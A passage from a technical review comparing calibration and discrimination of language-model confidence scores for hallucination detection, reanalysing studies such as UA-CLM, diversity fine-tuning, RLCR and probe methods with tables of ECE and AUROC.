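The table applies this to three models that each get 66 of 100 answers right. The second model is the example from the discussion of ECE, which gets 30 of 40 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 36 of 60 at 0.6. The third gets 63 of 70 right at 0.99 and only 3 of 30 at 0.90.

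| Confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.228 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.134 | 0.288 | 0.87 |

The third model has the worst calibration and Brier score, but it is by far the best for finding errors, because its 30 less confident answers include 27 of its 34 mistakes. Relabelling its two confidence levels as 0.9 and 0.1 would cut its Brier score to 0.09, while the best relabelling of the second model's levels would give 0.22.

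Raising resolution requires information that the old score lacked. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) got some by asking 12 models, after each task, to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and also things like the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence on average. Picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results inflates that gain somewhat.

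### Do calibration and discrimination go together in practice?

Better calibration by itself often doesn't help detect hallucinations. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of scoring answers for hallucination, using 150 questions and four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Check whether evidence implies the claims | 0.368 | 0.584 |
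| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| The model's rating of its own claims | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Judge model, reversed | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Retrieve evidence, then check, reversed | 0.510 | 0.454 |

The best-calibrated score was barely better than guessing, and the two that detected errors best were badly calibrated.

The semantic entropy result needs some caution, though, because Cherif reversed three scores after finding that these models gave more varied answers when they were right than when they were wrong. The ECE of 0.083 is therefore for a score that treats agreement between answers as a sign of error, which nobody would have chosen in advance. Replacing a score s with 1 − s also usually changes its ECE, although Cherif writes that the reversal has no effect on calibration.

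The error rate also ranged from 2.5% on grade-school science questions to 93% on TruthfulQA, so the pooled AUROC partly measures how well a score separates the datasets. *HalluScan* shows that good calibration and poor discrimination can occur together, but not how often.

A 2025 comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between calibration and discrimination, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Comparing two models' ECE is therefore little help in predicting which is better at flagging its own mistakes.

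### What calibrated numbers are good for

Calibration helps a user choose a confidence threshold, which a ranking of answers alone can't do. If confidence is calibrated, a user can show only answers above 0.9 and expect at most 10% of them to be wrong. The expected error rate is the average of 1 − c over the answers shown, where c is the confidence. With an uncalibrated score, someone has to grade a sample of answers to find the right threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose answering only when confidence is above a stated target, which also depends on calibrated confidence.

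Calibration can therefore change which answers a fixed threshold catches, even if the ranking stays the same. If answers scored below 0.8 are withheld in the four-answer example, the user sees all four with the original scores, including both errors, and none with the rescaled scores. A test that counts errors caught at a fixed threshold would show a large improvement in detection, although the scores separate correct answers from errors no better than before.

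Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness because its confidence can be used to flag errors. But a model with the same accuracy that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is also calibrated, and its scores can't be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. The advantage they describe therefore requires discrimination as well as calibration.

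### Calibration within groups

Calibration is more likely to help detect hallucinations when it holds within groups of answers as well as on average. Multicalibration requires this for every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show why multicalibration can help with detection.

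A calibrated confidence score can still give similar values to groups of answers with very different accuracy. One study examined Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions, using a confidence score already calibrated by topic. Among answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers.

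These percentages imply that the first group had 34 answers, 17 of them right. If all 87 answers had the same score, the AUROC would be 0.50. Using each group's accuracy as its confidence raises the AUROC to 0.76. The correction improves the ranking because it takes into account what the reasoning looked like, which the original score did not.

To apply this to a whole dataset, the researchers had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Each question defines a group. The algorithm then finds the combination of group and confidence level where the score is furthest from the observed accuracy, giving more weight to larger groups. It replaces the score there with that accuracy and repeats until the remaining errors are small. The method doesn't change the language model that wrote the answers.

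The table gives the Brier score on new questions from each dataset. "Overall" means calibrated on average, without groups.

| Dataset | Overall | By topic | By topic and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. The main results don't include AUROC, but the scores in the first column were already calibrated on average, so most of the later improvement probably comes from higher resolution.

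Adding a group can make the score worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case where this happens because an early correction gives the same score to answers that should have kept different scores. If every answer formed its own group, each calibrated score would have to equal the true probability that the answer is right, and no score could do better. Ordinary calibration guarantees so little because it treats all answers as one group.

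Training with a proper scoring rule can improve discrimination for a similar reason. The expected loss falls when the model corrects its confidence levels, and also when it learns to distinguish correct from incorrect answers that used to get the same confidence.

### The price of withholding answers

A system that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some right ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation to measure how many. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave the right ones higher confidence on average, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped a lot. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that any loss of right answers would come from the scores' limited ability to separate right from wrong (AUROC 0.71).

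Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers discarded was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC was 0.95 or higher.

The error rate here is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. For every 100 questions, the model at 0.71 gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and withholds the other 59, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong. To get that figure down to 5%, the model would have to withhold far more of its right answers, about 97% by a calculation from the published distributions.

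The share of right answers discarded also depends on the shape of the simulated distributions. A score with only two levels, where the low level contains 80% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, also has an AUROC of 0.71, but reaching the same 5% target would discard 38% of right answers instead of 52%. At an AUROC of 0.85, a two-level score could reach the target by discarding 10% instead of 28%. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors and right answers kept, because neither ECE nor AUROC shows how many right answers would be discarded to reach a particular target.

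### Is there a limit to discrimination?

They conjecture that language models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their true answers from their false ones. On this view, models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at identifying which facts they haven't learned. The argument applies to models that answer from memory, without search or other tools.

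Their main evidence is that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini got 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. They also cite four other findings:

- Probes trained to detect truth in a model's activations often fail on new kinds of statements.
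- Models make some errors with high internal confidence.
- Training a model to confess its misbehaviour worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations.
- Longer reasoning often increases hallucinations and makes models less willing to abstain.

In a 2025 comparison on SimpleQA Verified, a version of SimpleQA, most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The more cautious models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

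All of this is consistent with a fundamental limit, but also with the simpler explanation that nobody has yet built a good enough detector. Refusal rates are particularly weak evidence of a limit, since a developer may choose to have a model guess even when it could detect that it was guessing. Some researchers argue that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues reply that this would require a single representation of truth covering even the rarest facts, and they doubt that one exists.

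Newer results show that AUROC can exceed 0.85, at least for some questions. Xi and colleagues used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a linear probe on a model's activations after it has finished reasoning but before it answers. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions not used in training the probe, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.913 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.812 for the model's stated confidence. The probe was also much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 compared with 0.529. The supervised model trained by Xie and colleagues averaged 0.91 on free-form tasks, though these included mathematics and questions with supporting passages.

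Other parts of the probe experiment support the conjecture. On SimpleQA Verified, the probe's AUROC for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, was only 0.63. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC was about 0.65 for both models. The probe mostly detected which questions a model could answer, which is enough to warn a reader about a doubtful topic but helps little in choosing the right answer from several candidates.

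Yona and colleagues propose hedging as a way around the trade-off. Suppose a model has several answers, each 60% likely to be right. Withholding them all loses the correct ones, while stating them all as fact misleads the reader four times in ten. If the model instead presents them as uncertain, the reader gets the information and knows to check it. Calibration helps here even though the model can't tell which of these answers are wrong. But hedging doesn't help with errors the model makes confidently, and hedged errors still count as hallucinations under the broader definition used here.

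### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" to describe how often a model produces a piece of information, not how confident it is that an answer is right. A model is calibrated in their sense if the facts and falsehoods that it generates with probability z make up, on average, about a fraction z of such statements in natural text. The title therefore doesn't imply that better-calibrated confidence makes hallucinations worse.

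For arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, they prove that with probability of at least 99%

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the share of the n training examples whose fact appears exactly once, F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of possible false ones. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and H is much larger than F. If half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a model calibrated in this sense should invent about half of its lunch reports.

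A model's confidence can match its accuracy even if the model isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and if it gave each of its answers a confidence of 1, that confidence would match its accuracy. But it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it never produces the many other statements found in natural text. A model that hallucinates often can also have confidence that matches its accuracy. For example, a model that invents half its lunch reports could give each one a confidence of 0.5.

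Kalai and Vempala caution that their result doesn't prove hallucination is inevitable, since training after pre-training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this trade-off by concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well, and hallucinations became less common. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the theorem's assumptions, a model that still produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated.

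Yona and colleagues list the theorem among the theoretical reasons why hallucinations persist, but the theorem doesn't limit how well a score can detect them. It assumes that the training data contain only true statements and that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. A detector that flagged every statement absent from the training data would therefore catch all the hallucinations, usually with few false alarms because nearly all possible unseen statements are false.

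## What did fine-tuning experiments find on hallucination detection?

Calibration and discrimination can improve separately, so we need experiments to tell whether a given kind of training helps with both. UA-CLM is a good test case because its loss is meant to improve calibration and hallucination detection together. The loss favours high entropy on wrongly predicted tokens and low entropy on correct ones.

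### UA-CLM on short answers

Krishnan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2, Gemma-2B and LLaVA, which takes images as well as text. The text questions came from CoQA and TriviaQA. LLaVA answered questions from OK-VQA, which are about pictures and require outside knowledge. The researchers trained on 20% of the data and ran the experiments with three random seeds. To measure uncertainty, they sampled five answers to each question at temperature 0.3.

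The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama-2-7B.

| Training | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 0.832 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.689 | 0.837 |
| UA-CLM | 0.774 | 0.842 |

On CoQA, UA-CLM's AUROC was 0.085 higher than standard fine-tuning's but only 0.027 higher than the original model's. About two thirds of the 0.085 gap arose because standard fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.058. On TriviaQA, standard fine-tuning did not lower AUROC, and UA-CLM scored 0.005 higher than standard fine-tuning and 0.010 higher than the original model.

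The right comparison depends on the reason for fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on CoQA from 84% to 93%, so a developer who wants that accuracy will fine-tune anyway and should compare the two losses. A developer who only wants to detect errors could skip fine-tuning and give up little.

If we assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, we can roughly convert these AUROCs into the share of wrong answers caught. On CoQA, a cut-off that wrongly flags 20% of the right answers would catch about 54% of the wrong answers from the model before fine-tuning, 44% after standard fine-tuning and 59% after UA-CLM. If the model is right 93% of the time, about four in five flags would be false alarms even with UA-CLM.

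Overconfidence may not explain all of the drop after standard fine-tuning. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so it can fall when a model stops making the errors that were easiest to spot. Suppose a model makes 16 errors, of which 9 have an AUROC of 0.9 against the right answers and 7 have an AUROC of 0.6. The overall AUROC is 0.77. If fine-tuning corrects the 9 easy ones and changes nothing else, the overall AUROC falls to 0.6, although the model is no worse at flagging the errors that remain. But Krishnan and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning lowered entropy on wrong tokens, so overconfidence probably explains some of the drop.

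The low sampling temperature also affects these results. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, five samples will all agree 75% of the time at temperature 0.3, compared with 17% at temperature 1. Semantic entropy is 0 whenever they agree, so it misses much of the model's uncertainty. A loss that spreads out the probabilities can recover some of that uncertainty, but so can a higher temperature. Krishnan and colleagues chose 0.3 on a pre-trained model, and the best temperature for a fine-tuned one may be different. Lamb and colleagues found that a fitted temperature improves discrimination, so it is important to compare the models with each at its own best temperature.

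### Better calibration, nearly the same detection

On TriviaQA, UA-CLM brought Llama-2-13B's confidence much closer to its accuracy, cutting ECE by 39%, from 0.224 to 0.137. But it hardly changed the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising only from 0.841 to 0.845.

The difference of 0.004 could easily be chance. Even with 10,000 test questions, an AUROC of about 0.84 has a standard error of 0.004 to 0.005 if 70% of the answers are right. Averaging over three seeds reduces the randomness from training, but not from the choice of test questions.

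Krishnan and colleagues' headline figure is a 17.1% relative improvement in hallucination detection, not a gain of 17.1 percentage points in AUROC. For example, a 17.1% increase from 0.65 would give 0.76, an absolute gain of 0.11. By the same method, the CoQA gain from 0.689 to 0.774 is 12%, and the gain over the untouched model is less than 4%. Relative gains in AUROC are also hard to interpret because random guessing scores 0.5 rather than 0. Measured from 0.5, the CoQA gain from 0.689 to 0.774 is 45%.

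Accuracy on OK-VQA also dropped after fine-tuning, leaving more errors to detect.

### A weak baseline and an unusual biography test

Krishnan and colleagues compared UA-CLM with other methods, including Kapoor and colleagues' calibration tuning. They downloaded the published calibration-tuned models instead of retraining them, so the UA-CLM models, unlike the calibration-tuned ones, had been trained on questions from the test datasets.

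They also scored these models by entropy and perplexity rather than by the probability that an answer is correct, which calibration tuning trains them to produce. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method detects more errors.

On biographies, UA-CLM raised the AUROC of predictive entropy from 0.512 to 0.737, but that of semantic entropy only from 0.528 to 0.535, barely better than guessing. Semantic entropy probably failed because it groups whole answers. Two biographies of the same person rarely imply each other in full, so almost every sample forms its own group, whether its facts are right or wrong.

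The gain in predictive entropy is large, but it may not reflect better detection of false claims, because the grades measured how closely the texts resembled biographies written by GPT-4. Longer texts tend to have higher predictive entropy and may also match the reference less well, so length could affect both the entropy and the grades. Checking each statement against evidence, as the LoVeC tests did, would show whether the biographies with higher entropy contained more errors.

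No other group appears to have repeated the UA-CLM experiments. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists a later version of *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning* for 2026 under a new title, but this is the same study rather than a replication. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and it is unclear whether the loss would help current models.

### Training a model to vary its answers

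UA-CLM is designed to make the model less certain of wrong tokens. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, instead train a model to give more varied answers, so that semantic entropy can be used to detect errors the model would otherwise repeat. In a pilot test on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations.

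Their method starts from a question and its reference answer. A language model rewrites the answer several times, seeing its earlier versions and sampling at a gradually higher temperature. A judge model discards the whole set if any version has a different meaning. The researchers then use the rewritten answers in two ways:

- **Diverse supervised fine-tuning** uses each version as a separate training example, with the ordinary next-token loss.
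- **Diverse DPO** trains the model to prefer a list of differently worded answers to a list of nearly identical ones. Both lists give the same correct answer.

Both methods train the model to vary the wording of its answers, not the meaning. Every version of an answer in the training data is correct, so the model would minimize its loss by putting all the probability on one meaning, spread over many wordings. The hope is that when the model has to use different words, it will keep the same meaning if it has learned the answer but drift to a different claim if it is guessing.

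One SQuAD question asks what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50 (white). Before training, the model answered "Orange" all nine times, so semantic entropy was 0. After training, it gave answers such as deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. It was still wrong, but the disagreement among its answers now made the error detectable. When asked what can be split into oxygen and hydrogen, the trained model kept mentioning water in different phrases.

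Li and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote one answer at temperature 0.05, which the researchers graded, and then nine more at temperature 0.8, which they used to compute semantic entropy. The table shows results averaged over the three models. NQ-Open is a set of real Google queries.

| Training | AUROC: TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open | Accuracy: TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
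|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.683 | 64.8% | 27.0% | 29.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.708 | 55.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Diverse fine-tuning | 0.794 | 0.736 | 0.717 | 58.5% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| Diverse DPO | 0.795 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 65.8% | 27.6% | 29.8% |
| Diverse fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 58.4% | 26.8% | 30.3% |

Using both stages gave the highest average AUROC, 0.761 over all nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.712 for the untouched models. Standard fine-tuning reached 0.736, about half of that gain. In Krishnan and colleagues' CoQA experiment, by contrast, standard fine-tuning made detection worse. Its effect on detection seems to vary, so it is important to report results for the untouched models as well.

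The individual scores are noisy. All the accuracies are consistent with a test of 400 questions, and if the AUROCs come from the same questions, each has a standard error of about 0.025, as large as the average gain over standard fine-tuning. But the two-stage method beat standard fine-tuning in all nine combinations, by 0.006 to 0.040, and that consistency is better evidence than any single score.

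On TriviaQA, the higher AUROC came with a loss of accuracy. A rough estimate of the net effect again assumes normal curves and a cut-off that flags 20% of right answers. Out of 100 questions, the untouched models would make about 35 errors, 16 of them unflagged. With both stages of diversity training, they would make 42 errors, 15 of them unflagged, so the extra errors cancel almost all of the improvement in detection. Diverse DPO alone would leave about 13 errors unflagged and keep slightly more right answers, which makes it the best option on this dataset.

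Li and colleagues also measured the share of hallucinations missed when the entropy cut-off is set to pass 80% of right answers. On NQ-Open, this share fell from 33.7% before training to 19.0% after diverse fine-tuning without DPO. On SQuAD, it fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Entropy rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones.

### Is it only extra randomness?

Sampling at a higher temperature is a simpler way to get varied answers, and Li and colleagues tried it with the models that hadn't been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models' average AUROC was 0.053 higher at temperature 1.0 and 0.059 higher at 1.2. These figures favour fine-tuning somewhat, because they are based on the best-scoring of the three trained versions for each combination. Even so, a higher temperature doesn't seem enough to reproduce the effect.

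A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by using the fine-tuned model only as a detector and letting the original model answer. Li and colleagues tested this by using the fine-tuned model's semantic entropy to predict the original model's errors. Its average AUROC was 0.692, compared with 0.712 for the original models' own semantic entropy, though they describe the signal as transferable. The fine-tuned model's entropy was the better predictor for Qwen on all three datasets and for Mistral on NQ-Open, and the worse one in the other five cases.

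Grading may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers accept an answer if it exactly matches the reference or if a language model trained to recognise implication classifies the reference as implying it. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of check to group answers. If unusual wording makes that check fail, a correct answer may be marked wrong and also get high entropy, which would count as a successful detection. Diversity training produces more unusual wordings. For example, it changed the model's low-temperature answer to the electrolysis question from "Water" to "Water electrolyte pair".

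Semantic entropy can also flag correct answers as hallucinations, especially on NQ-Open, where a question can have several good answers. When asked where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body, Llama-3-8B named cells, enzymes and white blood cells in different samples. Its graded answer was right, but the variety gave it high semantic entropy. More diverse answers would make these false alarms more common.

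Li and colleagues report no ECE, so their experiments can't tell us whether calibration improved.

### Newer models without special training

Semantic entropy is already informative in some newer models. Phillips and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA without calibration training. They also trained a probe on each model's activations for the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

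| Model | AUROC: semantic entropy | AUROC: probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Three of the four models score close to or above the 0.842 that Llama-2-7B reached with UA-CLM. The studies graded and sampled answers differently, so this doesn't show that the newer models are better detectors. But the best and worst of the four differ by 0.13, far more than the 0.01 that UA-CLM added on TriviaQA.

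The probe and semantic entropy detect partly different errors. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34 to 0.54, and a logistic regression that combined the two usually did better than entropy alone. The improvement was most useful at low error rates. On biomedical questions, no entropy cut-off let Ministral answer a substantial share of questions while keeping its error rate below 15%. Adding the probe lowered the error rate Ministral could reach. Like calibration tuning, this approach needs graded answers, but it doesn't change the model or its accuracy.

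Larger models may give a useful signal without semantic entropy. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) found that on SimpleQA, semantic entropy and the average token entropy of a single answer both had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o. Token entropy did better on HotpotQA (0.73 compared with 0.67) but worse on DROP, which asks questions about passages (0.61 compared with 0.67). GPT-4o is now an old model, but these results suggest that a new training method should also have to beat the signals that take the least compute.

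How a score is computed can matter more than training. Xie and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B whether its TriviaQA answers were correct. Using the raw probability of "Yes" as the score gave an AUROC of 0.520, but dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" raised this to 0.775. For Qwen3-4B, the same change raised AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.829.

### A replication of RLCR

Another group, Lee and Lee, tested RLCR, the reinforcement learning method that rewards both correctness and accurate stated confidence. They trained three models on mathematics problems, and RLCR lowered ECE in all of them. Its effect on discrimination varied much more. AUROC stayed at 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.51 to 0.76 for Qwen3-8B.

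Those gains are relative to the starting model's stated confidence, which was often little better than guessing. A harder baseline to beat is the average token probability of the answer in a model trained only for correctness, which needs no confidence training. The table compares this baseline with RLCR's stated confidence on the kind of question used for training.

| Test | ECE: token probability | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: RLCR |
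|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

RLCR was better calibrated in all four tests, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better in only one. In the HotpotQA test, token probabilities would have been slightly better than RLCR for finding the most doubtful answers to check first, even though their ECE was twelve times as high.

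A separate model trained to predict errors also did well in Lee and Lee's tests. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, higher than RLCR's in both cases, with similar or slightly worse ECE. Damani and colleagues' classifier also beat RLCR at discrimination on mathematics.

### Changes in ECE and AUROC across methods

The size of a gain depends heavily on the starting point. Models that haven't been trained to state their confidence often start with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6, which leaves far more room for improvement than semantic entropy's 0.84 on TriviaQA. The methods also use different confidence signals, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

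UA-CLM and Xie and colleagues' supervised training are the easiest to compare, because both were tested on TriviaQA and began with an ECE above 0.2 and an AUROC above 0.8. Xie and colleagues' method, which trains on graded answers, raised AUROC by 0.079, compared with 0.004 for UA-CLM. The models and graders differed, but the gap is plausibly explained by the training data. With graded answers, a model learns which of its own complete answers are wrong, whereas UA-CLM learns only from mismatches with individual reference tokens.

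In the table, "untouched" means the model before the study's own training, and the diversity result is an average over three models and three datasets. CURE, which trains confidence in individual claims, improves discrimination but not calibration, the opposite of UA-CLM.

| Training | Model and test | Compared with | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-CLM | Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | Standard fine-tuning | 0.224 → 0.137 | 0.841 → 0.845 |
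| Diverse fine-tuning, then DPO | Average of nine tests | Standard fine-tuning | Not reported | 0.736 → 0.761 |
| Supervised, with graded answers | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Untouched | 0.255 → 0.050 | 0.829 → 0.908 |
| GRPO for correctness | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Untouched | 0.255 → 0.191 | 0.829 → 0.869 |
| Ordinary DPO | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Untouched | 0.255 → 0.172 | 0.829 → 0.851 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B, five datasets | Untouched | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
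| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Untouched | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| RLCR, repeated by Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Untouched | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| RLCR, repeated by Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Untouched | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 0.76 |
| RLCR, repeated by Lee and Lee | Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | Untouched | 0.63 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.80 |
| CURE, second stage | Llama-3.1-8B, FactBench | First stage | 0.157 → 0.159 | 0.605 → 0.648 |

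## Does trained confidence hold on unfamiliar questions?

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kinds of questions they were trained on. When people ask about other subjects, a confidence score can help in two ways. It can flag a prompt as out of domain, meaning that its subject or format is unlike the fine-tuning data, or it can identify wrong answers on the new subject.

A confidence score can be good at detecting out-of-domain prompts but bad at detecting wrong answers, or the reverse, because a model may answer an out-of-domain prompt correctly. For example, a model fine-tuned on questions about news stories may still have learned in pre-training that tryptophan is the amino acid involved in blue diaper syndrome.

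Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 familiar questions right and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A confidence score that gives every familiar question the same high value and every unfamiliar one the same low value separates the two domains perfectly. Over all 200 answers, its AUROC for separating right from wrong is 0.70, because the unfamiliar questions account for 40 of the 50 errors. Among the unfamiliar questions alone, the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Withholding every low-scoring answer would remove those 40 errors along with 60 right answers.

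### UA-CLM and biomedical prompts

Krishnan and colleagues tested domain detection with Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on CoQA, using biomedical questions from BioASQ as the out-of-domain prompts. AUROC here is the probability that a random BioASQ prompt gets higher uncertainty than a random CoQA prompt, whether or not the answers are right.

| Uncertainty score | Standard fine-tuning | UA-CLM |
|---|---|---|
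| Token entropy | 0.783 | 0.903 |
| Perplexity | 0.766 | 0.893 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.906 |

The gains are large for every score except predictive entropy, but the two sets of prompts differ in more than their subject. Each CoQA prompt included a passage, from which a model can often copy its answer. The BioASQ prompts contained only a question, so the model had to rely on memory. The format alone could therefore separate the two sets, even if the biomedical subject made no difference.

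The models may also have been more uncertain on BioASQ because its questions were harder. The fine-tuned models got about 93% of CoQA questions right, and they probably did much worse on biomedical questions without a passage. Krishnan and colleagues don't report accuracy on BioASQ, so some of the higher uncertainty there may reflect wrong answers.

A better test would vary subject and format separately, by adding biomedical questions with passages and general questions without them. TriviaQA could supply the general questions, since many of CoQA's are follow-ups such as "Where?" or "Who is his opponent?" that make no sense without their passages. If uncertainty rose as much for trivia as for BioASQ, the score would mainly reflect the missing passage. If it also rose for biomedical questions with passages, it would reflect the subject or its difficulty, and comparing biomedical and general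 questions that the model answers equally accurately could separate those two.

The test also needs to include the model before fine-tuning, because otherwise we can't tell whether UA-CLM taught it to recognise unfamiliar prompts or only preserved an ability that standard fine-tuning damages.

### UA-CLM on a second dataset

Krishnan and colleagues tested error detection on new questions by training Llama-2-7B on CoQA and testing it on TriviaQA, then doing the reverse. They compared only the two fine-tuned models in this test. The table adds results from their main experiments for the model without fine-tuning and for UA-CLM trained on the test dataset. All values are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

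| Training | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: token entropy | CoQA: semantic entropy | CoQA: token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.581 |
| Standard, other dataset | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.595 |
| UA-CLM, other dataset | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.753 | 0.646 |
| UA-CLM, same dataset | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.696 |

UA-CLM beat standard fine-tuning both when trained on CoQA and tested on TriviaQA and when the datasets were swapped. With semantic entropy, however, the CoQA-trained UA-CLM model detected TriviaQA errors slightly less well than the model without fine-tuning, and the TriviaQA-trained one beat that model on CoQA by only 0.006. Most of UA-CLM's advantage on new questions came from avoiding the harm that standard fine-tuning did to error detection.

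Token entropy improved more. With it, the CoQA-trained UA-CLM model reached 0.827 on TriviaQA, close to the untouched model's 0.832 with semantic entropy. Token entropy needs only one answer rather than the five samples used for semantic entropy, so UA-CLM may let detection on new questions use less computation even where it doesn't make detection better. Comparisons with the untouched model are still rough because answers were graded with ROUGE-L.

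### Stated confidence on new subjects

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, to state a confidence with each answer. They sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They set the target confidence to the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement. For example, if answers with 90% agreement were right 70% of the time, the target was 0.7.

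The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), school mathematics and TriviaQA. The last three datasets in the table were not used in this training.

| Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
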